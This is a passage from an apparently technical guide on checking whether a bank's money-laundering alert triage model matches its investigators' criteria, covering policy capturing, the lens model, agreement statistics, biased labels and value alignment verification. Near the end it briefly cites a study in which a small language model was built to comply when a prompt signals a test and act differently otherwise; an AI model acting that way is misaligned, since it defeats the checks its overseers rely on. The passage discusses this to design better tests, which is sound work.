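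A low consistency ratio shows only that the answers are consistent with each other. AHP weights are always positive, so the bank has to ask separately whether a feature raises or lowers risk. The basic method also can't represent interactions between features. With 20 feature groups, each investigator would again have to compare 190 pairs.

Experts' stated weights may also come from their bank's manual. *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, 2024) reports polls of 1,497 practitioners in LinkedIn groups and interviews with nine. It concludes that experts often rely heavily on their organisation's framework, sometimes at the expense of independent judgement, and that fear of repercussions influences their assessments. The sample was self-selected, and respondents could skip any of the five single-question polls. Still, a bank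 that asks its own staff for weights should keep the answers anonymous and recognise that they may resemble its alert rules.

Ferwerda and Reuter (2024), in *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risk*, examined the risk assessments of eight systemically important countries and found that most relied largely on expert opinion, which the governments had collected without following well-developed methods. Those experts were judging sectors of the economy, but some precautions also apply to alerts. Every investigator should get the same written question and answer it alone before any discussion, and the answers should be kept on file.

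### A small policy-capturing study

Policy capturing uses a person's decisions to infer how much weight they give each feature of a case. In the procedure described in *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), a person judges a set of cases, and researchers fit an equation that predicts those judgements from the cases' features. The fitted weights are the person's "policy". By 1970, a decade of research had shown that a simple weighted sum could predict many professionals' judgements about as well as the reliability of those judgements allowed.

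For the four features in the running example, a bank could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the cases.** Four yes-or-no features have 16 combinations. The team writes each one up for four kinds of customer, such as a café, an import firm, a taxi company and a student, which makes 64 alerts. "New" should mean opened within the past year, so that a new account can plausibly have a record of tax payments.
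2. **Repeat some of them.** Sixteen alerts appear again in a later session, with names and dates changed so that investigators do not recognise them. At three minutes each, the 80 alerts take four hours.
3. **Collect the judgements.** As in the four-cell review, investigators work alone and estimate how many of 1,000 such alerts would deserve investigation, and data scientists convert the answers to log-odds.
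4. **Fit each investigator's weights.** The team does this separately for every person before averaging anything.

Every feature is present in half the alerts and uncorrelated with the others, which is rarely true of real alerts. The number of cases follows a rule of thumb from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). Under that rule, fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per feature before they predict new cases better than equal weights do.

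A balanced design also makes the fitting simple. The average effect of cash is the average answer for alerts with unusual cash minus the average for alerts without it. Suppose one investigator's answers average −4.6 with neither cash nor country, −3.2 with cash only, −3.9 with the country only and −1.7 with both. New accounts raise the answers by 0.1 on average and tax payments lower them by 0.3. The fitted policy is

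log-odds = −4.5 + 1.4*C* + 0.7*G* + 0.1*N* − 0.3*T* + 0.8*CG*

The next table compares this policy with the points the same investigator gave in a direct rating, and with the reinforcing model from earlier. For the policy and the model, each percentage is the feature's average effect on the 64 alerts, ignoring sign, as a share of the total. All the figures are invented.

| Feature | Stated | Inferred | Triage model |
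|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual cash | 30% | 55% | 39% |
| High-risk country | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| New account | 20% | 3% | 12% |
| Regular tax payments | 20% | 9% | 16% |

The model gives new accounts less weight than the investigator's stated weights do, but more than the inferred weights do. The inferred weights are better evidence of how the investigator decides, but the discrepancy is worth discussing with the investigator, who may believe new accounts deserve more attention than they get in practice.

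Even 64 cases give only rough estimates of one investigator's weights. If the answers scatter around the equation with a standard deviation of 1.0, each average effect has a standard error of 0.25, so the true effect of a new account could easily be zero or 0.5. The interaction has a standard error of 0.5, so an estimate of 0.8 is weak evidence that this investigator treats cash and country as reinforcing each other. Averaging ten investigators who share the same rule would reduce the interaction's standard error to about 0.16. But if half of them react strongly to cash and the rest ignore it, the average won't describe any of them.

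The repeated alerts show how much of the scatter is inconsistency. If the first and second answers correlate at 0.7, no equation can be expected to correlate with single answers at more than √0.7, or 0.84. A fitted policy that reaches 0.80 has then captured nearly everything systematic in the judgements, but one that reaches only 0.55 is missing a rule, perhaps that the investigator treats students differently from firms. With only 16 repeats, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, so pooling the repeats of all investigators is safer.

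### The lens model

An investigator's judgement can be poor because the weights are wrong or because the investigator applies good weights erratically. Egon Brunswik's lens model separates the two. Brunswik, a psychologist, compared the visible features of a situation to a lens through which people perceive something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a customer is laundering money. Later researchers turned this into an equation:

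*r* = *M* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *U* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

It requires two fitted equations based on the same features, one that predicts the truth and one that predicts the person's judgements.

- *r*, achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- *M*, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is high when the person's weights resemble the best ones.
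- *R*ₑ, predictability, is the correlation between the truth and the predictions of its equation.
- *R*ₛ, consistency, is the correlation between the judgements and the predictions of their equation.
- *U* is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive when the person makes good use of combinations or information that the equations lack.

(Psychologists write *G* for *M* and *C* for *U*, but those letters already stand for the country and cash features.)

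Goldberg applied the equation to 29 clinical psychologists who tried to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients. They rated 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, using only the 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. On average, *M* was 0.68, *R*ₑ 0.46, *R*ₛ 0.77 and *U* 0.08. The first part of the equation comes to 0.24 and the second to about 0.05, and their sum is close to the actual average achievement of 0.28. The main limit was the questionnaire, since even the best weighted sum of its scores reached only 0.46.

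A bank rarely knows the truth about an alert, so it usually cannot calculate an investigator's achievement, but it can use the triage model's score in place of the truth. Then *r* measures agreement between the investigator and the model, and the equation shows where any disagreement comes from. Suppose their weights are identical (*M* = 1), the investigator's consistency is 0.75, and a weighted sum correlates with the model's score at 0.95. If *U* is zero, their agreement is only 0.71. A reviewer who saw only that figure might look for a difference in criteria when there is none.

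Conversely, high agreement on scores can hide different weights for the lesser features. The invented investigator and the triage model in the table above give considerably different weights to new accounts and tax payments, yet their *M* on the 64 designed alerts is 0.96 because both give most of the weight to cash and the country.

### How well models of experts perform

If inconsistency is mostly noise, an equation that applies an expert's own weights consistently should be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg tested this and found that 25 of the 29 psychologists were less accurate than their own equations. Equations fitted to only a tenth of the patient profiles were also more accurate than the psychologists on the remaining profiles in 72% of comparisons.

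The improvement was small, from an average correlation of 0.28 to 0.31. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation to 0.35, and fitting an equation to that average did not raise it further. For a bank, this favours averaging the ratings of a panel of investigators over building a careful model of its most respected one.

Dawes asked whether the experts' weights were responsible for the improvement at all. He and a colleague built 10,000 equations for each of several tasks, with random weights but the correct sign for every feature. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome.

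| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

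Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights did better. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing features and knowing whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but an equation using the coded features did.

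These results suggest that a bank should trust its investigators more on which features matter, and in which direction, than on exact weights. Exact weights may still matter in triage, because Dawes measured success by correlation across all cases, which a rare feature barely affects. Changing the weight of a court order from 3 to 0.5 would leave the correlation almost unchanged, but it could lead the bank to close the few alerts in which the order was decisive.

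One banking study at first seemed to contradict the pattern. Libby, whose work Dawes describes, asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and equations fitted to their judgements were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios were highly skewed. After he rescaled them, 72% of the equations beat the officers they modelled. Cash amounts are likely to be skewed too, because a few customers deposit far more than the rest. Data scientists should therefore consider taking logarithms of the amounts before fitting an investigator's weights.

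The broadest evidence comes from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which combines lens model results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. Average achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81 and consistency 0.80. With perfect consistency, the judges would have reached an achievement of about 0.64. These figures come from the working paper. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ somewhat. A later review of 31 studies, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in study design, which may have biased their conclusions about what makes judgement better or worse.

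Experts in the 2007 data were no more accurate than novices. Their matching was lower, at 0.68 against 0.83, but their tasks were also less predictable. After adjusting for that, Karelaia and Hogarth found that expertise had no effect on accuracy or matching. Experts did apply their weights more consistently, so investigators who are consistent are not necessarily right.

Two other findings affect how a bank should run its study. In tasks with more than three features, people reached 0.62 when they had to find or interpret the information themselves and 0.46 when researchers gave it to them. A paper-based policy-capturing study may understate what investigators can do with a real case file, so it is worth including some complete files from past alerts. People did not measurably improve when they learned the outcome of each judgement, but they did when they were told how the features relate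 to the outcome. Investigators get little of either kind of information, because few SARs lead to police work they can see.

### What is known about money-laundering investigators

Very few published studies appear to measure how often money-laundering investigators agree with one another on the same alerts. This is a serious gap, because a model cannot be expected to match expert judgement more closely than experts match each other.

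Medicine offers a rough comparison. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), clinicians reviewed alerts that a computer had raised about patients. On one of the questions, pairs of clinicians in one group gave the same answer in 61% to 73% of cases. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, ranged from 0.23 to 0.45. The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

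where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The correction for chance agreement is larger in triage, where most alerts are false. Suppose two analysts each escalate ten of the same 100 alerts and have five of those in common. They agree on 90 alerts, but two analysts who each escalated 10% at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is only 0.44. Each analyst also closed half of the alerts the other escalated.

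Ogbeide (2023), in *An exploratory examination of anti-money laundering risk assessment*, tested how accurately experts and novices judged 12 short money-laundering cases, six of which had ended in a conviction. Participants said whether the activity was suspicious and then how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. Ogbeide scored them by the average of (*confidence* − *correctness*)², where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong.

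Novices gave slightly more correct answers than experts, and both groups were overconfident, the experts slightly more so. The comparison is less damaging to the experts than it sounds, because a court convicts only on strong evidence, whereas a bank must report when it cannot rule out laundering. An investigator who found an acquitted defendant's transactions suspicious would have been wrong by Ogbeide's measure but might have been right to file a SAR. Both groups also preferred false alarms to missed cases, which the reporting duty encourages. Twelve cases are too few to show whether experience helps, but the result is a good reason to test investigators before treating their weights as a standard.

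### When the labels are old decisions

Agreement between a model and a panel of investigators is weak evidence that the model's criteria are right if the model was trained on the same team's past decisions. The analysts' colleagues will probably find the criteria sensible even if the whole team is mistaken. Goldberg quotes two other psychologists who similarly argue that, in models of experts, averaging several judges removes their individual quirks but not the misconceptions they share.

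According to FinTech Global's *Hawk's AI agent matches analyst accuracy in AML reviews*, the payments company Alviere ran the vendor Hawk's AI agent on old alerts that Alviere's analysts had already decided. The agent escalated every alert they had confirmed as genuine and recommended closing 98% of those they had dismissed. This is good evidence that the agent can reproduce Alviere's decisions, but it doesn't measure how many launderers the analysts missed. If any of the 2% of dismissed alerts that the agent didn't recommend closing involved real laundering, the test would still count the agent's decision as an error.

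Using SARs as labels is still circular, because filing a SAR is itself a decision, made later in the process. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, notes that measures such as the share of alerts that lead to a SAR reflect how many reports are filed, not how useful they are to the authorities.

Once a filter is running, it affects its own future training data, because nobody investigates the alerts it closes. Suppose alerts on small import firms score 0.03 and the system closes any alert that scores below 0.05. If the bank records these closures as false alarms, the next model will learn from hundreds of import firms that were labelled harmless without being examined, and will score such firms even lower. If the bank leaves the closed alerts out, the next model will be trained only on import firms whose other features were alarming enough to reach an analyst. Their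 escalation rate could make import firms in general look riskier than they are.

*Research on the Construction of a Human-Machine Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering System* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends analysts the alerts about which the model is most uncertain, then uses their decisions to train it further. This is an efficient way to improve how the model separates open from closed alerts. But if the model is confidently wrong about import firms, this method may not correct the error, because it sends analysts other alerts instead.

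Random sampling of closed alerts can reveal such errors. The Dutch Banking Association calls this below-the-line sampling and points out two limitations. Samples are usually small, and analysts often give sampled alerts a shortened review, for example without contacting the customer, so the resulting labels are not quite equivalent to ordinary ones. In the earlier example of five mistakes among 600 closed alerts, a random sample of 100 would have a 40% chance of containing no mistakes. When the bank retrains the model, it should also weight each sampled alert by the number of closed alerts it represents, which is 50 if the bank reviews 2% of them.

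The bank can reduce this circularity further by choosing panel members who did not decide the training alerts, including some from outside the bank. Designed cases also help, because they can include combinations that past analysts rarely saw.

### Two medical precedents

In a well-known case of a model contradicting experts, US researchers in the mid-1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced readable rules, including one in which asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real, though, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

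A neural network had been more accurate, but the researchers decided against it because they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned. Caruana and co-authors returned to the data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using records of 14,199 patients. Their model, of the same type as the explainable boosting machine, also learned the asthma pattern, but doctors could see the term and correct it.

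The algorithm and the doctors both had the facts right. But the recorded deaths reflected the intensive care patients had received, and the hospital needed to know what would happen without it. Banks can create the same distortion. If a specialist team vets politicians thoroughly when they open accounts and keeps documents that explain their payments, few alerts on politicians will end in a SAR. A model could then learn that being a politician lowers the risk, and closing those alerts would remove part of the scrutiny that had kept the number of SARs low.

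*Expert-augmented machine learning* (Gennatas et al., 2020) presents a systematic method for using disagreements between expert judgement and data. The researchers derived 126 rules from intensive-care records, each describing a group of patients with a higher or lower risk of dying in hospital. Fifteen clinicians judged each group's risk relative to all patients, but were not asked to set any weights. The researchers then compared the clinicians' ranking of the rules with the ranking by actual death rates.

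The rankings agreed on most rules. The researchers studied the rules with the most disagreement and found one miscoded variable and one hidden confounder, a factor outside the model that distorted the apparent effect of another factor. Removing rules on which clinicians and data strongly disagreed improved predictions for new patients and let the model learn from fewer records.

A bank could copy most of this procedure. It would turn the triage model into a few dozen descriptions, such as "new account with unusual cash", and have investigators judge how risky each kind of alert is. But a bank's escalation rates reflect the opinions of earlier analysts, whereas hospitals record deaths regardless of what doctors believe, so the bank would partly be comparing one group of investigators with another. Dropping every rule on which the two groups disagreed could also remove patterns that investigators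 had overlooked, and finding those patterns is one reason to use machine learning.

### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When investigators and a model disagree, the model may have learned the data badly, the data may be distorted, or the investigators may be wrong. A bank can check these possibilities in that order. For example, a model might lower the scores of small import firms even though investigators consider them riskier than average.

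1. **Confirm that the disagreement is real.** Data scientists change only the customer type in a sample of alerts and rescore them, then retrain the model to see whether the effect persists. They also check that both sides used the same scale and that the gap exceeds the investigators' own inconsistency on repeated cases.
2. **Compare the model with its labels.** Suppose past analysts escalated 6 of 300 alerts on small import firms, or 2%, and 10% of otherwise similar alerts on other firms. The model has then reproduced its labels correctly. If the labels had shown the opposite, the fault would lie in the model, perhaps because of a correlated feature or too few examples.
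3. **Find out how the labels arose.** The bank breaks down the escalation rate by team, month and analyst. If analysts escalated 5 of 60 import-firm alerts before a backlog built up and 1 of 240 afterwards, the labels probably reflect the backlog. It should also ask whether earlier vetting or restrictions on the account kept the number of escalations low.
4. **Reinvestigate a sample blind.** Investigators who worked on neither the original alerts nor the panel examine 150 of the import-firm alerts closed during the backlog, mixed with other alerts. They do not see the original decision or the model's score, and they carry out a full investigation, including contact with customers where necessary.
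5. **Ask the panel for its reasons.** The investigators may rely on something in the case file that the model never receives, such as invoices that don't match the goods.

If the reviewers in the fourth step would escalate 14 of the 150 alerts, or 9%, the true rate is probably between 6% and 15%. That is far above the rate during the backlog and consistent with the rate before it, which would mean the data were distorted. It would not prove the investigators' claim that import firms are riskier than average, since similar alerts on other firms had a rate of 10%. The model and the investigators would both have been wrong, but the model's error would have been larger.

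| Check | Model error | Distorted data | Expert error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the training data | Contradict the model | Agree with the model | Agree with the model |
| Escalation rate by team and month | Usually stable | Often uneven | Usually stable |
| Blind reinvestigation | Supports the experts | Supports the experts | Supports the model |

Data can be distorted even when the rate is stable, because a mistaken policy that applied to every team would not show up in the breakdown. Blind reviewers can also share the profession's misconceptions. Where possible, the bank should therefore give more weight to evidence that does not depend on an analyst's opinion, such as forged invoices, feedback from the police or a later conviction. For rare risks, there may be too few alerts to make any of these comparisons.

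If the model is wrong, the bank should constrain it, add the missing feature or retrain it. If the labels are distorted, the bank should correct or remove them before retraining, because training on them again would bring the problem back. If the investigators were wrong, the bank can keep the model's weight, record the evidence and revise its guidance to staff. Until it knows which of these applies, it should send the disputed kind of alert to analysts instead of letting the filter close it.

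## When two sets of criteria count as matching

A bank that has the investigators' weights and the model's weights side by side still has to decide how close they need to be. "The model matches our experts" can mean four things:

- same decisions: both escalate the same alerts and close the rest
- same ranking: both put the alerts in the same order of risk, including ties
- same weights: both give each feature the same share of the total weight
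- same response: when one fact in an alert changes, both decisions change in the same way or both stay as they were

### Weights, rankings and decisions

Suppose an investigator gives 3 points for unusual cash, 2 for transfers to a high-risk country and 1 for a new account, and escalates any alert with at least 4 points. The table compares this rule with three models. The case (1,0,1) has unusual cash and a new account but no transfers to a high-risk country. E marks an escalation.

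| Case | Expert: (3,2,1), threshold 4 | Reweighted model: (5,4,1), threshold 6 | Stricter model: (3,2,1), threshold 5 | Swapped model: (3,1,2), threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0,1,0) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (0,1,1) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| (1,0,0) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| (1,0,1) | 4 E | 6 E | 4 | 5 E |
| (1,1,0) | 5 E | 9 E | 5 E | 4 E |
| (1,1,1) | 6 E | 10 E | 6 E | 6 E |

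The reweighted model gives the country 40% of the total weight and the new account 10%, while the expert gives them 33% and 17%. The model still makes the same decisions as the expert in all eight cases and ranks them in the same order, so a reviewer who required the weights to match would reject it over a difference that doesn't affect its decisions or ranking.

The weights could differ even more. The expert ranks (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) equally, so cash must weigh as much as the other two features together. Any weights of the form (*u* + *v*, *u*, *v*), with *u* greater than *v* and both positive, produce the same ranking. Cash then always has half the total weight, but the new account can have any share between 0 and 25%. Features that can take any value, such as an amount in euros, leave less freedom. If all the features were like this, ranking every possible case would determine the weights,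 apart from their scale.

The stricter model has the same weights as the expert but a higher threshold, so it closes (1,0,1). The swapped model makes the same decisions as the expert but gives a new account more weight than a high-risk country. Both escalate unusual cash when there is at least one other warning sign. Their decisions would differ if the bank raised the threshold to 5, because the expert would then close (1,0,1) and the swapped model would close (1,1,0).

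| If two rules have the same | they also have the same | on condition that |
|---|---|---|
| weights | ranking | both add up the same features, coded in the same way |
| weights | decisions | the thresholds also match, on the same scale |
| ranking | decisions | both cut the ranking at the same point |
| decisions in every possible case | response | (no further condition) |
| response in every possible case | decisions | they agree on at least one case |

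The last row holds because any alert can be turned into any other by changing one fact at a time. If two rules agree on the first alert and their decisions change together at each step, they also agree on the last alert. None of the other rows holds in reverse. The reweighted model has the same ranking with different weights, and the swapped model makes the same decisions with a different ranking.

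*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem for reward functions, the formulas that score an AI agent's behaviour. It groups all the formulas that would produce the same data, since no amount of that data can distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless if every formula in the group gives the same result in the intended use. By this standard, two sets of criteria need only make the same decisions if the bank uses them to filter alerts at a fixed threshold. They must also rank alerts in the same order if the bank sorts the queue by score or expects to move the threshold.

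Rankings can also match partially. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, applies a standard measure of rank agreement, Kendall's tau-b, to a person's preferences and a reward function:

τ = (*P* − *Q*) / √[(*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀)]

*P* is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, *Q* the number in opposite orders, and *X*₀ and *Y*₀ the numbers tied in only one ranking. Eight cases form 28 pairs. The expert and the swapped model order 25 of them alike and two differently, and both tie the other, so τ is 23/27, or 0.85. The stricter model has a perfect τ of 1, although it closes an alert that the expert would escalate. A bank that reports τ therefore has to compare decisions as well.

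In a study with 11 practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues found that access to the coefficient raised the rate of choosing good reward functions by 41%. But in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, only after about 100 comparisons did the coefficient do clearly better than chance at predicting which agents would be preferred.

### Features that always occur together

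The table of implications covers every possible case, but a bank's records contain only the cases that happened. Suppose that in past alerts every new account sent money to a high-risk country and no older account did. Only four of the eight combinations then appear in the data. One model gives 2 points each to cash and a high-risk country and ignores the account's age. Another gives 2 points each to cash and a new account and ignores the country. Both escalate at 4 points.

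| Case | In past data | Expert | Country model | New-account model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | yes | close | close | close |
| (0,1,1) | yes | close | close | close |
| (1,0,0) | yes | close | close | close |
| (1,1,1) | yes | escalate | escalate | escalate |
| (1,1,0) | no | escalate | escalate | close |
| (1,0,1) | no | escalate | close | escalate |

The two models score every recorded alert identically, as in the earlier example of unusual cash and round sums, so more alerts of the same kind could not show which feature the model uses. The difference would matter if a customer of ten years began sending cash to a high-risk country.

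The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with the same flaw. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

A bank can settle the question by writing the two missing cases and scoring them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such cases "distinguishing levels" and proposes training on them. It assumes that a reliable signal shows the right answer in each. A bank has no past outcomes for alerts that never occurred, so its investigators would have to supply the answers.

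### Value Alignment Verification

Writing out every case soon becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum asked how few questions could establish that an agent's values match a person's. They compared such a set of questions to a driving test.

The agent moves through a series of situations and collects rewards, each a weighted sum of features. It counts as aligned if every course of action that is best by its own weights is also best by the person's. The two sets of weights don't have to be equal. In each situation, the agent's weights only have to make the right action score higher than the wrong ones, which gives an inequality. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two, and the weights that lead to acceptable behaviour are those on the right side of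 every cut.

Many of these inequalities follow from others and can be dropped. The rest become the test questions. If an agent's answers satisfy them, its weights must lie inside the region, even if it never reveals them.

The method carries over to the expert's alert rule. Call the model's unknown weights *a* for cash, *b* for the country and *c* for a new account, and its threshold *t*. Four of the eight cases are enough:

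- (1,1,0) must be escalated, so *a* + *b* ≥ *t*
- (1,0,1) must be escalated, so *a* + *c* ≥ *t*
- (1,0,0) must be closed, so *a* < *t*
- (0,1,1) must be closed, so *b* + *c* < *t*

Cash alone falls short of the threshold but reaches it with either of the other features, so *b* and *c* must both be positive. Adding a new account to (1,1,0) raises its score, so the model also escalates (1,1,1). Removing one or both features from (0,1,1) lowers its score, so the model also closes the other three cases.

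Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, reports that specifying a rule that adds up *n* yes-or-no features and applies a threshold takes at least *n* + 1 test cases, and that the average over all such rules is at most 2*n*. With 20 features, that means at least 21 cases and an average of no more than 40. *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (2017) notes that the worst case takes all 2ⁿ combinations. A model that closes every alert is an example, because any single combination might be an exception.

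Brown and colleagues proved that an exact test exists if the agent always acts on its own weights and uses the same features as the person, and if the tester can ask about the agent's weights, rewards or preferences between courses of action. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the number of questions stays constant even when the test covers infinitely many environments.

For testers who can only watch the agent act, the researchers offer heuristic tests, which an aligned agent always passes but a misaligned one may also pass. They tried exact and heuristic tests in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes, and approximate tests in a driving simulation. These results support the method, but they come from simulations and don't show how well it would work on bank alerts.

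### Whether the assumptions hold for alerts

The method assumes that the person's weights are known, but a bank can only estimate its investigators' weights from stated ratings or past judgements. In the example, (1,0,1) scores exactly 4, so if the expert's true weight for a new account were 0.9, the right answer would be to close the alert. A sound model could then fail the test because the bank had misestimated the expert's weights. The bank can avoid this by asking the whole panel to decide each test case and scoring the model only on cases where nearly all investigators agree.

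*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) replaces the idea of a single true set of values with a population of people's requirements, each with its own measure of error, kind of cases and tolerance. It examines whether a model that meets a sample of these requirements will also meet the rest. For a bank, one requirement might be that the model miss no more than 2% of the structuring cases a particular investigator would escalate. The paper's guarantee covers only the population that the sample represents, so it would not extend to a risk that none of the investigators had thought of.

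Comparing weights assumes that the model and the investigator use the same features, which is a strong assumption. If an investigator relies on invoices that the model never receives, two alerts can have identical inputs to the model but differ to the investigator. If the investigator escalates only one of them, no choice of weights will make the model match both decisions. A bank can look for such pairs in its past alerts before adjusting weights. The model may also use a feature, such as a postcode, that the written test case leaves out. Data scientists should rescore each such case with several realistic values for the missing features, and treat the case as failed if any of them reverses the decision.

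Linearity matters most for safety. Suppose a model uses the expert's weights and threshold but subtracts 3 points when a new account sends money to a high-risk country, perhaps because many such customers in the training data were migrants supporting their families. The model passes all four test cases, but it gives (1,1,1), the alert with all three warning signs, 3 points and closes it.

Anthony's approach also covers rules with interactions, but it needs a longer test. With 20 features and all 190 pairwise interactions, the minimum rises from 21 cases to 211. Models without such a simple formula are even harder to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every instance. This matters less for a small triage model, because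 a computer can score every combination of 20 yes-or-no features under both the model and the fitted expert policy. Investigators can then review a selection of the disagreements.

The last assumption is that the agent's answers match how it acts. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows that an agent's values cannot be identified from its passing a finite set of tests if it can pick up signs that it is being tested. He trained a small language model to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled a test and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. He built the model to prove that this can happen, so the result is not evidence of how often it does.

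A fixed scoring formula gives the same inputs the same score in a test and in live use, but an invented alert with an empty transaction history is a different input from a real alert. It is safer to change one fact in a real alert and run it through the live system. Language models that triage alerts call for more caution, because a model's answer to "which of these is riskier?" may not reflect how it handles either alert in live use. The model should receive test cases as ordinary alerts, with nothing marking them as tests.

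Later research has mostly tried to make such tests shorter or more widely valid. *ConeCut* (Bambroo, Brown and Marasović, University of Utah, 2025) addresses how to remove redundant comparisons on a large scale. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for rewards that stay valid across environments instead of fitting only one. A bank faces a similar problem if it builds its test on alerts about private customers, since the test may not show much about how the model treats companies.

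### Why cases near the threshold tell most

A small difference in weights changes decisions only on alerts whose scores are close to the threshold. The alert with unusual cash, transfers to a high-risk country and regular tax payments scores −2.70 in log-odds under the additive model, just above the 5% threshold of −2.94. If the weight of cash fell from 1.2 to 0.9, the model would close the alert. Under the reinforcing model, the same alert scores −1.2 and would stay open after the same change, so we could not use it to detect the difference.

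The four test cases for the expert's rule score 3, 3, 4 and 5, all within one point of the threshold of 4, while the four unnecessary cases score 0, 1, 2 and 6. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) states that a closed case belongs in the minimum test if and only if a boundary can pass through it and still separate the closed cases from the escalated ones.

Investigators are also least sure about cases near the threshold, so a bank may want several versions of each case, each with a different kind of customer. A disagreement that persists across all versions is more likely to come from the weights than from one investigator's hesitation.

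U.S. Bank, a large American retail bank, capped the number of alerts from several of its monitoring rules, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). Its staff regularly investigated samples from just below the cut-off. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed had led to a SAR. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* quotes an employee who put the averages for the four rules tested at between 30% and 80%.

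If a triage model's scores are accurate probabilities and its threshold is 5%, only about one in twenty alerts just below the threshold should deserve investigation. If half of them did, either the scores or the threshold would be badly wrong. U.S. Bank based its alert limits on the number of investigators it had. Staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank lacked the people to handle more alerts and stopped testing alerts below the thresholds in April 2012. A later review of suppressed alerts, mostly from six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led the bank to file 1,528 late SARs covering more than $318 million.

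Samples from just below the model's threshold miss its most confident mistakes. The bank therefore also needs cases near the expert's threshold, because the model may confidently dismiss them.

### How high agreement can hide serious errors

Agreement measured on ordinary alerts mostly reflects the common, easy ones. Suppose 10,000 alerts a year go to the model that subtracts 3 points for new accounts with transfers to high-risk countries. The expert would close 9,000 and escalate 1,000, of which only 20 have all three warning signs. The model closes those 20 and makes the same decision as the expert on all the others.

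Agreement is therefore 99.8% and Cohen's kappa is 0.99. The model finds 98% of the alerts that the expert would escalate, but none of those with all three signs.

The overall figures also weight every alert equally. If those 20 alerts involve €500,000 each on average and the other 980 involve €10,000, the model closes alerts covering about half the money the expert would have investigated.

More random sampling is an inefficient way to find this error. A sample of 100 alerts has an 82% chance of containing none of the 20, and a sample of 500 still has a 36% chance. A single written case with all three signs would reveal it.

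A bank should therefore choose some test cases because they are serious, even if they are rare or far from the threshold, and report the results for each kind of case separately. It still needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because the chosen cases appear in the test at different rates than in practice.

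## Regulatory risk exposure as the second standard

A model and a panel of investigators can agree on every test case and still overlook a whole kind of laundering, because neither learns much about schemes the bank has rarely caught. The bank therefore needs a second standard, the risks it must legally control. This standard also involves opinion, since Ferwerda and Reuter found that even national risk assessments rest largely on expert judgement. But those experts consider crime across a whole country, not just one bank's past alerts.

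### Two meanings of exposure

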